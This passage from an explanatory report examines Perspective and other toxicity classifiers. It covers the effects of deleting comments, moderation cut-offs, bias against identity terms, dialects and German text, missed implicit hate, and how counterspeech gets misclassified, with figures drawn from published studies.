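Deletion had substantial effects. The table compares the estimated effect of deletion with the average just below the cut-off. Violations in the table are comments that Facebook later hid or deleted.

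| What the team measured | Average just below | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Later violations in threads with up to 20 comments | 1.5 | −0.95 |
| Later comments in those threads | 27.7 | −13.2 |
| First-time offenders' violations in the next 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 |
| First-time offenders' comments and posts in the next 7 days | 13 | −4.6 |

In short threads, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting a comment prevented about 0.88 violations per thread by people other than its author. This suggests that removing one threat early can stop others from joining in. They found no significant effect in longer threads, perhaps because fewer people would have noticed the deleted comment.

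Violations fell partly because people commented less. In the first week, first-time offenders wrote about a third fewer comments and committed about half as many violations. After 28 days, they had 0.19 fewer violations than they would otherwise have had, but the difference in comments was no longer statistically significant. The team concludes that people returned to commenting but followed the rules more closely. The data fit that conclusion, although the estimate for comments after 28 days is too imprecise to rule out that people were still commenting less.

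The study has the same weakness as the one on Twitter, because Facebook's own moderation systems detected most of the later violations. An author who learned to phrase threats less openly would therefore appear to have stopped making them.

Hiding comments had no significant effect on either violations or commenting. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports similar results from two randomised trials, one on comments and one on posts, covering 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours.

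One possible reason is that people may not realise their comments have been hidden, whereas Facebook sent a warning with every deletion and suspended repeat offenders for a day. The study can't separate the effect of removing a comment from that of telling the person who wrote it. Hiding a comment can still protect the people who would have seen it, even if the writer learns nothing.

The results apply only near the cut-offs Facebook had chosen. They do not show what would happen if a site deleted comments at a much lower score, where more of its deletions would be mistakes. They also do not show the full effect of deletion, because Facebook would have hidden most comments just below the higher cut-off instead of leaving them in view.

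### Two cut-offs with moderators in between

A site can combine automatic decisions with human ones by using two cut-offs. It publishes comments below the lower one, rejects those above the higher one and asks moderators to read the rest. Applied to the example of a million comments a day, with the low and high cut-offs used together, the result looks like this:

| Score | Abusive | Acceptable | What the site does |
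|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high cut-off | 10,000 | 4,900 | Rejects them |
| Between the two | 6,000 | 44,100 | Moderators read them |
| Below the low cut-off | 4,000 | 931,000 | Publishes them |

Moderators have to read 50,100 comments a day, which would take about 58 people at The New York Times's 2017 pace. Even if they make no mistakes, the site still wrongly rejects 4,900 comments a day and publishes 4,000 abusive ones. Moderators could prevent the wrong rejections by also reading the top group, but that would take about 17 more people.

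Moderator, the open-source program that Jigsaw developed with The New York Times, supports a similar process with a person in charge. Rieder and Skop describe sliders that select all the comments in a range of scores, so that a moderator can, for example, deal with everything below a certain score at once. One of their interviewees said this "really lightens up the mental load" of knowing that something awful could appear at any moment. But a moderator who acts on comments in bulk doesn't read each one.

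### Reviewing the highest scores or the least certain ones

Few sites have enough moderators to read every comment they would like to check. The obvious approach is to start with the highest scores. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested starting instead with the comments the model is least certain about.

One measure of uncertainty is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability that a comment is toxic. The result is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.02 when *p* is 0.98. A moderator will usually agree with the model about a comment at 0.98, so reviewing it rarely changes the decision. At 0.5, the model is as likely to be wrong as right, so human review is more useful.

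In their simulation, moderators read a fixed share of the comments and always judge them correctly, while the model decides on the rest. The team measured how often the model would have been wrong about the comments it passed on, which they called review efficiency. The accuracy of the whole system is then:

joint accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

Suppose a model classifies 96 percent of 100,000 comments correctly and 4,000 incorrectly. If moderators read 5,000 of these comments, and the model would have been wrong about 40 percent of those, they correct 2,000 mistakes. The combined accuracy of the model and moderators rises to 98 percent.

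Accuracy can mislead when toxic comments are rare, so the team preferred a version of AUC that also gives the system credit for human corrections. They trained models on Wikipedia comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. A standard BERT model had higher accuracy on the news comments (96 percent, against 92 percent on Wikipedia), but its AUC fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news comments, where it was much worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones.

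The team tested five ways of estimating uncertainty and let moderators review between 0.1 and 20 percent of comments. Reviewing the least certain comments consistently gave a higher joint AUC than reviewing the highest-scoring ones. On Wikipedia comments, changing the order of review helped more than any change to the model. Review efficiency rose by more than 30 percentage points, although joint AUC rose by only about 0.01.

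When moderators could review a large share of comments, starting with the highest scores caught more of the model's mistakes than starting with the least certain comments. This advantage appeared at a smaller share on the news sites, where about 2.5 percent of comments were toxic, than on Wikipedia, where nearly 10 percent were. Joint AUC was still better when moderators reviewed the least certain comments first, so the better strategy can depend on the measure used.

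The assumption that moderators never make mistakes is most doubtful for the comments this strategy sends them. People often disagree about comments that score near 0.5, so two moderators might well reach opposite decisions. Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the strategy with real moderators.

The most uncertain comments, those equally likely to be toxic or harmless, can also have Perspective scores well above 0.5. If the scores are calibrated on a half-toxic dataset and 2 percent of a site's comments are toxic, the even split comes at about 0.98. In the study of Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, it came in the band above 0.9. On such sites, the most uncertain comments are largely the highest-scoring ones, and moderators who followed Jigsaw's suggestion to spend extra time on scores from 0.3 to 0.7 would spend it on mostly harmless comments.

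The choice also depends on whether the site lets the model remove comments by itself. If a moderator must approve every removal, a queue sorted by uncertainty could delay the removal of the most obvious abuse. For such sites, Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending moderators both high-scoring and uncertain comments.

### Jigsaw's warning and the sites that rejected comments automatically

Two of the four researchers behind that simulation worked at Jigsaw, and their model alone made the decision on at least 80 percent of comments. Yet Jigsaw's documentation listed fully automated moderation as a use to avoid because, as Rieder and Skop quote it, "[m]achine learning models will always make some mistakes". Conversation AI gave sites similar advice and suggested that scores could also help readers choose what to read and commenters reconsider what they had written.

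Coral followed this advice in its 2017 announcement. It wrote that Perspective was "a long way from being ready" to make decisions without people, and promised that a person would always make the final decision. Andrew Losowsky, Coral's head, later told Rieder and Skop that showing commenters the warning was also a way to be open about the use of AI.

Some integrations, such as OpenWeb's, rejected some comments automatically. OpenWeb's system combined Perspective with the company's own algorithm. The experiment with Jigsaw added a warning before the rejection step, but a comment could still be rejected if the user ignored the warning. OpenWeb also let publishers suspend people who repeatedly tried to post a rejected comment.

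ThemeHouse's add-on went further by letting administrators block every post that reached a single cut-off on a single attribute. At the error rates of the example's high cut-off, a third of the blocked posts would be acceptable. Blocked posts never enter the moderation queue, so moderators would learn of a mistake only if the author complained.

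## Harmless comments that score high

Some commenters are wrongly flagged more often than others. In September 2017, seven months after Perspective's launch, *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" had a toxicity score of 0.87, while "I am a man" scored very low. On a site with Coral's default cut-off of 0.8, the first sentence would have triggered a warning.

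Vasserman's 2019 slides give more examples from a model that Jigsaw trained without correcting for the problem. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52, and a one-line definition of a Muslim scored 0.46.

### How a neutral word raises the score

People who attack a group online usually name it. If a large share of the training comments containing "gay" are abusive, a model makes fewer mistakes on those comments by treating the word as a sign of abuse. It then also gives high scores to harmless comments that contain the word.

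*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traces the problem in Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, where the word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. The paper reports similar figures for 12 other terms. In its test data, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then by Bayes' theorem about 58 percent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005).

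| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

According to Google, Jigsaw had audited the raters' labels before anyone noticed the problem and found them accurate. A second audit found that most comments with terms for race, religion or gender were toxic. By the estimates in the table, this was true only of comments with "gay", but Google may have been describing a different set of comments. Either way, checking the labels more carefully would not have helped, because the data lacked harmless comments with these words.

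Personal names can have the same effect. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) describes how a model can learn to associate a name with negativity if people often mention it in negative contexts. According to a critic's post in the AI Incident Database, Jigsaw gave a different reason for the higher scores of names such as "DeShawn". It said they came from how the model handled words outside its vocabulary, and that the vocabulary happened to include the typical names of white Americans. This explanation would not apply to the model Jigsaw introduced in 2021, which has no fixed vocabulary.

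### Adding harmless text

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding harmless text containing the affected words. They listed 51 identity terms and looked for those that were unusually common in toxic comments. For each of these, they added passages from Wikipedia articles until the toxic share of texts with the term matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model was sensitive to length.

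The team assumed that text from encyclopedia articles was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages confirmed this for 99.5 percent of them. The correction needed 4,620 passages, compared with 127,820 comments in the original training data.

To test it, they slotted the identity terms into template sentences such as "I am [term]" and "I hate all [term]", which gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. A fair model should make about as many mistakes with one term as with another. The team added up the differences between the false positive rate for each term and the rate for all the sentences together:

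false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

Here FPR is the overall false positive rate, and FPR_t is the rate for sentences containing the term *t*. The team trained each model ten times and compared the corrected model with the original and with a control trained on the original data plus 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia.

| | Original | Control | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
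| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |

The differences for 51 terms can't add up to more than 51, so the totals presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 to about 10 percentage points. The correction removed less than a third of the unevenness, but it barely reduced overall accuracy. In the control, extra text alone did not help.

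Rebalancing can also increase false positives. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, built their own classifiers from the Civil Comments data, where 14.9 percent of comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 6.8 percent of the others. One of their neural networks had a false positive rate of 3 percent for comments that mentioned an identity and 1 percent for the rest. After they trained it on equal numbers of each kind of comment, including artificial ones, the rates rose to 11 and 6 percent. The ratio between the two rates fell, but the gap in percentage points widened.

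### Three measures of a shifted score

An equality difference depends on the cut-off at which somebody calculates it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed measures that work without one. They divide comments into those that mention a particular group and all the others, which they call the background, and calculate AUC for three combinations:

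- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means the model can't tell them apart.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value means that harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value means that abuse involving the group scores too low, which leads to false negatives.

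Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to TOXICITY@1, the first version of Perspective's English model, and TOXICITY@6, a 2018 version that included the correction Dixon and colleagues had developed. The table gives BPSN AUC on the template sentences.

| Term | TOXICITY@1 | TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
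| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With the first version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group 57 percent of the time. Yet subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, meaning that the model distinguished harmless sentences such as "I am homosexual" from toxic ones such as "I hate all homosexual people" almost perfectly, but gave both kinds high scores. The cut-off that suited other sentences therefore did not work for sentences containing the word, although a separate one would have worked well.

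The sixth version was much better by this measure, but the scores were still not normal. Another measure in the paper, which compares harmless sentences with each other, implies that a harmless sentence with "gay" outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 98 percent of the time in the first version and about 97 percent in the sixth. In the sixth version, most of these sentences scored below the toxic ones but still above other harmless ones.

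Template sentences are also an easy test, so the team ran a harder one on 1.8 million real comments, with labels for the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. In comments of fewer than 100 characters, the sixth version was better for most groups. The exceptions included black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless text. Across comments of all lengths, the results changed much less, and Vasserman summed up the outcome in a slide presentation as "mixed results".

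In 2020, an outside check, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”*, compared scores for 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 0.32, and the same sentence beginning "As a French man" scored 0.03. The correction had therefore not removed the effect, although 0.32 is well below the cut-offs most sites use. The word "Roma" did not score high, but derogatory names for Roma people did, which fits the explanation that the model's scores depend on how people use a word.

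Lees and colleagues used the three measures again in 2022 to test the multilingual model. Native speakers wrote templates for 12 languages, and these generated about 2 million sentences. Most values were above 0.7, but BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower for the Korean and Japanese words for a homosexual person. A harmless sentence with one of those words therefore scored above a toxic sentence about somebody else at least half the time. These results were about as bad as those of the 2017 English model.

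The bias test covered the smaller version of the model. The live service used the larger version for Korean and Japanese, and that version may have done better or worse on the test. Lees and colleagues wrote that these terms needed further work.

### What a single cut-off does to a small shift

A modest shift in scores can cause a large change in errors, because few harmless comments usually score near or above the cut-off. Suppose the raw scores of harmless comments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a site sets its cut-off so that it wrongly flags 2 percent of them. The cut-off is then 2.05 standard deviations above their average score.

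Now suppose that harmless comments mentioning one group follow the same curve, shifted upwards by half a standard deviation. The cut-off is then only 1.55 standard deviations above their average, and the site wrongly flags 6 percent of them. The table shows the effect of the same shift at other cut-offs.

| Harmless comments flagged in general | Harmless comments about the group flagged | Ratio |
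|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 6% | 3.0 |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8 |

A stricter cut-off affects fewer people, but less equally. Someone who writes about the group is about twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged at the top of the table, and nearly five times as likely at the bottom.

This would hardly show in the site's overall figures. If 5,000 of 100,000 harmless comments mention the group, the 2 percent cut-off wrongly flags 300 of those and 1,900 of the other 95,000. The overall false positive rate is 2.2 percent instead of 2, but comments that mention the group make up 14 percent of wrong flags and only 5 percent of harmless comments.

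AUC would not reveal much of a problem either. If toxic comments score 2.5 standard deviations above harmless ones on average, with the same spread, subgroup AUC is 0.96 and BPSN AUC is 0.92. That 0.92 is slightly better than the 0.91 that Perspective's sixth version reached for "homosexual", even with three times as many wrong flags.

Because of the shift, the site in this example catches 83 percent of toxic comments that mention the group, compared with 67 percent of toxic comments in general. Members of the group get better protection from abuse, but their harmless comments about themselves are more likely to disappear. A higher cut-off for comments that mention the group would return the rates of caught abuse and lost harmless comments to their general levels, provided the site could recognise such comments and knew the size of the shift.

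Dixon and colleagues point out that whether these scores are unfair depends on how the site uses them. If it removes comments above the cut-off, people will find it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with that word may appear sooner, giving other commenters reason to complain.

### African American English and the people who rate it

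The shift can also affect people who never mention a group, because of the way they write. African American English is a dialect that many African Americans use, including on social media to signal a cultural identity. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" 0.06. Speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless. A greeting containing a reclaimed racial slur scored 0.90, while "What's up, bro!" scored 0.07.

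These pairs illustrate the problem but do not isolate the effect of dialect, since one sentence in each contains a word that many people consider rude. The study's main evidence comes from two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train hate speech detectors. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with a model based on 60 million tweets and census data. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowd workers were to have labelled it offensive (correlation 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

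The team then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives.

| Training data and label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These are error rates for the team's own classifiers, not for Perspective. They may be too low, because the team counted errors against the crowd workers' labels. If a worker wrongly called a tweet offensive and the classifier agreed, the team counted the classifier as correct. The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which on the smaller collection was higher for African American English (94.3 percent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 percent).

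The same pattern appeared in other tweets. In a collection of 56 million, the classifiers were more than twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive or abusive. In another collection, from users who had stated their race in a survey, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive" as tweets by white people. The team assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, which these comparisons cannot test.

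Sap and colleagues also tested whether extra information would change raters' judgments. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each version of the task. Without extra information, workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 percent of ratings. The share was 33.1 percent when workers saw the tweet's likely dialect, and 30.1 percent when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

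Dixon's remedy of adding more harmless text would not solve the problem with dialect. It helped with identity terms because the labels were right but the sample of comments was lopsided. Some of the labels on comments in dialect are doubtful, so adding more comments labelled by the same kind of raters would repeat the error. Jigsaw's own raters also judged each comment out of context.

In *Google's Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* (Vanian, 2019), Sap said that Perspective also labelled tweets in African American English as toxic when the team tested it the same way. Those results describe Perspective as it was in 2019. The 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues still relied on this study and a 2021 paper for its point about dialect, so it is unclear how much the later English models improved.

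### Reclaimed words and friendly insults

Some communities use insults as a sign of affection. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", a way of talking that helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. Drag performers exchange remarks that would be cruel between strangers, and a classifier that scores each remark in isolation cannot distinguish the affectionate ones from the cruel ones.

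*Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) summarizes the study as finding that an existing toxicity detector would routinely rate drag queens as offensive as white supremacists. The study also linked high scores to the words "gay", "queer" and "lesbian", four years after Jigsaw first tried to correct for them. The drag queens' scores therefore probably reflect both the words they use for themselves and the insults they exchange. Extra text from Wikipedia could help only with the words, since encyclopedia articles contain few friendly insults.

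Because the two groups have similar scores, a site with one cut-off for TOXICITY could remove as much from the performers as from the white supremacists, whose polite hostility may score quite low. The performers' high scores may not all be mistakes, though. Some readers would find their remarks rude, and rudeness is enough for a high score under the instructions that Jigsaw gave its raters.

Newer research suggests that the problem will outlast Perspective. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports a similar bias in language models. People within a community differ about reclaimed words, so there may be no single right answer for a model to learn. Automated moderation fails to capture this variation, according to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026).

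### The same comment in German

The largest shift that researchers found in Perspective's scores affected a whole language. AlgorithmWatch noticed it in 2020 with a polite comment that ended "This is my story, as a gay man". The comment scored 0.30 in English, 0.05 in French and 0.71 in German, so a site with a cut-off of 0.7 would have flagged only the German version.

Nogara and colleagues measured the effect on a much larger scale in September 2022, when they scored 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. German tweets scored much lower when translated into English, so ruder users in German-speaking countries are unlikely to explain the difference. The team also found a similar gap between German and English translations of Italian tweets.

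They then worked out what this would mean for moderation, using 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median difference in score between a tweet and its English translation was only 0.085, yet at a cut-off of 0.7, a site would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Across all the cut-offs they tried, the median increase in removals was 430 percent. This is the same effect as in the example with normal distributions, but larger because the gap was widest for tweets with high German scores.

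The gap also appeared in encyclopedia text, so politics and swearing cannot explain it. The team scored the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both languages, and the German ones scored higher. Nearly all the scores were low, so few of the summaries would have come near a cut-off.

The team ruled out several explanations. Tweets with letters such as "ä" and "ü" scored about the same as those without, and Swedish tweets, which use similar letters, did not get the odd repeated scores found in German. Common German words such as "nicht" (not) were slightly more frequent in the tweets with those scores, but the repeated scores also appeared in tweets without these words. The cause is still unknown.

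*From One to Many* (2024) found a similar difference in a small test of 50 toxic sentences translated into several languages. Average scores were highest in German and Portuguese, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. The sentences were toxic, so their high scores are not false positives, but the differences confirm that a score does not mean the same thing in every language.

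German scores were too high in tests from 2020 to the end of 2023, a period in which Jigsaw planned to move German to its new model. A Swiss news site with comments in German, French and Italian would have needed a different cut-off for each language to treat its readers equally. It could have found suitable cut-offs by scoring translations of its own comments, as Nogara and colleagues did.

### Jigsaw's replies

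In 2017 Jigsaw told Roberts that Perspective "will naturally improve over time". This was too optimistic, because more training comments with the same imbalance would have taught the model the same association. Perspective improved through work aimed at the problem.

Jigsaw was more specific in 2019, when its chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, told Vanian that Perspective, like other machine-learning systems, was susceptible to bias and that Jigsaw was working with Sap's team. He said that "context really matters" and that Jigsaw considered this when structuring its data, but he did not say whether it would give raters information about dialect or race. He also pointed to Jigsaw's model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and test results. A year later, Jigsaw did not answer AlgorithmWatch's detailed questions. In 2021 Jigsaw's chief executive, Jared Cohen, promised in VentureBeat's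 *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* to keep retraining the models while "minimizing bias".

Jigsaw's most useful reply was to release the comments with identity labels that Borkan and colleagues had used. It also ran a public competition that ranked models by the three bias measures as well as overall AUC. More than 3,000 teams took part. The winners used BERT models and weighted training comments according to the identities they mentioned. Hartmann and colleagues, otherwise severe critics, call Jigsaw's openness rare among commercial providers.

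The data does not show what caused the other shifts. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outsiders cannot tell whether Perspective scored a dialect too high because of the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets ahead of the service's closure, which will at least let researchers look for further patterns.

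Jigsaw also argued that low cut-offs make bias more likely, as it does in its advice on filtering training data. According to the post in the AI Incident Database, Jigsaw responded to criticism by labelling texts below a certain score as "not toxic". If a site acts only on scores above 0.8, it treats a comment that contains nothing else the same whether it scores 0.03 or 0.32.

This is a fair reply to some of the examples, but not to the sentences that scored 0.82, 0.87 and 0.95. Real comments also contain more than a statement of identity, so a mildly irritable remark that would otherwise score 0.7 might score above 0.8 because its author mentions being gay. A high cut-off wrongly flags fewer people, but the example with normal distributions shows that a larger share of them can come from the group whose scores are too high.

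## Abusive comments that score low, and the missing context

Although a single word can give a harmless comment a high score, an abusive comment can score low because none of its words are abusive or because what makes it abusive is elsewhere in the conversation.

### One sentence in two threads

The comment "See you at your place tonight. I'm bringing friends." could be a reply to a birthday invitation, or a stranger's threat to a woman whose home address another user posted an hour earlier. Perspective would receive the same nine words in both cases and return the same score, so no cut-off could stop the threat and publish the friendly reply. If the score is 0.1, for example, a cut-off of 0.8 lets both comments through and a cut-off of 0.05 stops both.

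A more accurate model of the same kind would not help. A perfectly calibrated score for this text would equal the share of its uses that are abusive. If people use these words as a threat once in every 500 uses, that score would be 0.002, and a site would be more confident in publishing the threat.

In their 2026 review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues list the context that a text alone lacks: the conversation, the community's norms, the speaker, the target and their relationship. Any of these can reverse a judgement. "You're dead" is ordinary talk during an online match but alarming under a politician's holiday photo. "Great argument!" is praise, unless it answers a comment calling someone "inherently stupid".

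### How often the previous comment changes the verdict

The exchange about the great argument is a real one from Wikipedia. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) used it in *Toxicity Detection* to introduce a test of how much context matters in practice. They gave 250 random replies from Wikipedia's talk pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the reply, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Three people in each group judged each reply's toxicity, and the team rounded their average to a yes or a no.

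| | Toxic with context | Not toxic with context |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic without context | 7 | 4 |
| Not toxic without context | 9 | 230 |

Context changed the verdict on 13 replies, or 5.2 percent, but only 16 replies counted as toxic in context, and people who saw the replies alone missed 9 of them. They flagged 11 replies as toxic, 4 of which were acceptable in context.

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Different people judged each version, so some verdicts would probably have differed even if both groups had seen the same thing. But a larger sample showed a difference in the same direction. Workers rated 0.6 percent of 10,000 replies as toxic without context, and 1.5 percent of another 10,000 with it. The workers who saw the context also had to say whether the previous comment was more or less toxic than the reply, a question the team added because people had been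 ignoring the context. That question may have made them look harder for toxicity.

Classifiers gained little from the same information. Perspective had an AUC of 0.79 against labels that people had given in context when it scored the reply alone, and 0.82 when the team pasted the previous comment in front. A BERT model trained on Civil Comments went from 0.78 to 0.82. Neither gain was statistically significant. The team also built models that took in the previous comment separately, but these did not consistently do better than models without it.

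Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of comments whose meaning depends on context. Only 151 of the 10,000 replies labelled in context were toxic, so a model trained on them learned from about 90 toxic examples and was tested on about 30 at a time. That is very little training data for learning how an earlier remark turns a polite sentence into an insult, and too few test examples to reliably detect a modest improvement. Pasting two comments together is also flawed, because a calm reply to an insult then contains the insult.

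The study therefore weakens the argument that most comments need context. On ordinary Wikipedia discussions, a site would reach the same verdict on about 95 percent of replies without looking at the previous comment. But the remaining replies may include much of the abuse, and the models of 2020 could not use the previous comment effectively.

The experiment also covered only a small part of the missing context. Nobody told the raters who wrote the reply or whether the two people knew each other, and in the birthday party example, the home address could be ten comments further up. The team suggests that context may matter more in sarcastic exchanges or discussions of communities that are often targets of abuse.

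Some newer models accept a longer conversation as input, but information about the people in it is harder to supply because a site would have to send details about commenters and their targets to the scoring service. Hartmann and colleagues warn that this increases the personal data held about the people it could harm most.

### Hateful ideas in polite words

Other abusive comments score low even though readers can recognize the abuse from the text alone. One sentence in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements about minorities, claims that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. It is an example of what researchers call implicit hate, with no slur, swear word or group name, yet few readers would miss the racism.

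In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured how often commercial moderation services miss abusive text. Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million requests to five services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's text moderation. The texts came from four English datasets, two of which, ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), concentrate on implicit hate. SBIC contains stereotypes and veiled insults written by people.

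| Service | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed | SBIC: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 55% | 22% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 64% | 16% | 42% | 32% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 52% | 7% | 25% | 13% |
| Google text moderation | 36% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| OpenAI moderation | 33% | 6% | 53% | 9% |

Perspective missed the largest share of hateful texts in both datasets. Google's service missed far fewer, but mainly because it flagged so much, including half of the harmless texts in SBIC. The 33 percent miss rate given for OpenAI's service is probably a mistake, because the audit also gives that service an accuracy of 70.3 percent on ToxiGen. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, and the service would have to miss about 54 percent of them to have that accuracy.

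On comments from Civil Comments, which are longer and more openly abusive, Perspective missed only 21 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent. Its AUC on this Jigsaw dataset was 0.97, in line with Jigsaw's published figures of 0.97 to 0.99. On the other three datasets it was between 0.70 and 0.83, so a site that relied on Jigsaw's figures would have expected too much of Perspective.

The cut-off was part of the problem on ToxiGen. Perspective ranked the sentences fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83, but most sentences, hateful or not, scored low. A lower cut-off would have caught more of the hateful ones, though on a real site it would also flag many more acceptable comments. Lowering it would have helped less on SBIC, where Perspective's AUC was 0.74.

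To see why the services failed, the audit used SHAP, a method that hides words in a sentence and estimates how much each one raises or lowers the score. The services relied heavily on the names of groups, which raised scores, while friendly words lowered them. In hateful ToxiGen sentences that Perspective missed, "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" were among the words that contributed most to the error. A sentence that calls a minority lucky to have been let into the country could therefore score too low.

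Two of the researchers then read a sample of the errors from ToxiGen and from HateXplain, a dataset of short and mostly explicit posts. They classed 24 percent of Perspective's misses as implicit hate. Another 8 percent used an indirect or unusual name for the target. They thought 11 percent of the misses were not hateful and were unsure about 12 percent, so the miss rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

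Perspective performed better for some groups than for others. On ToxiGen, using a version of AUC calculated for each group, it reached 0.90 for women but only 0.73 for LGBTQ people and 0.72 for Latino people. These figures come from a few hundred sentences per group.

Jigsaw's tests had already shown that its 2021 model did badly on veiled insults. After the 2021 update, Rosenblatt, Piedras and Wilkins built a separate set of test sentences. Their paper, *Critical Perspectives*, reported "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

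### Quoting abuse in order to object to it

Someone who answers a hateful comment often repeats part of it. Such replies, which researchers call counterspeech, can score higher than the comments they oppose. Suppose one user posts the claim about melanin in polite words and it scores 0.3. Another replies, "Saying that black people are worthless is disgusting," and this scores 0.85. With a cut-off of 0.8, the site publishes the racist comment and holds back the reply. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would hold back both.

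Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) measured this problem most clearly in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, several of whom complained that moderation systems flag people for calling out abuse. They then wrote 3,728 short sentences in 29 categories, made each sentence either plainly hateful or plainly harmless, and had five people check every one. In December 2020 they scored the sentences with Perspective's IDENTITY_ATTACK attribute, using a cut-off of 0.5.

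| Kind of sentence | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat | "I am going to shoot the next [group] I see." | 100% |
| Implicit derogation | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | 85% |
| Hate that uses a slur | – | 66% |
| Harmless use of a reclaimed slur | – | 28% |
| Objection that refers to abuse | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 18% |
| Objection that quotes abuse | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 16% |
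| Hateful phrase with a negation | "No [group] deserves to die." | 4% |

Perspective classified about 90 percent of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48 percent of the harmless ones. It misclassified all 51 sentences that used one of three reclaimed slurs, but correctly classified most of the 30 that used either of the other two.

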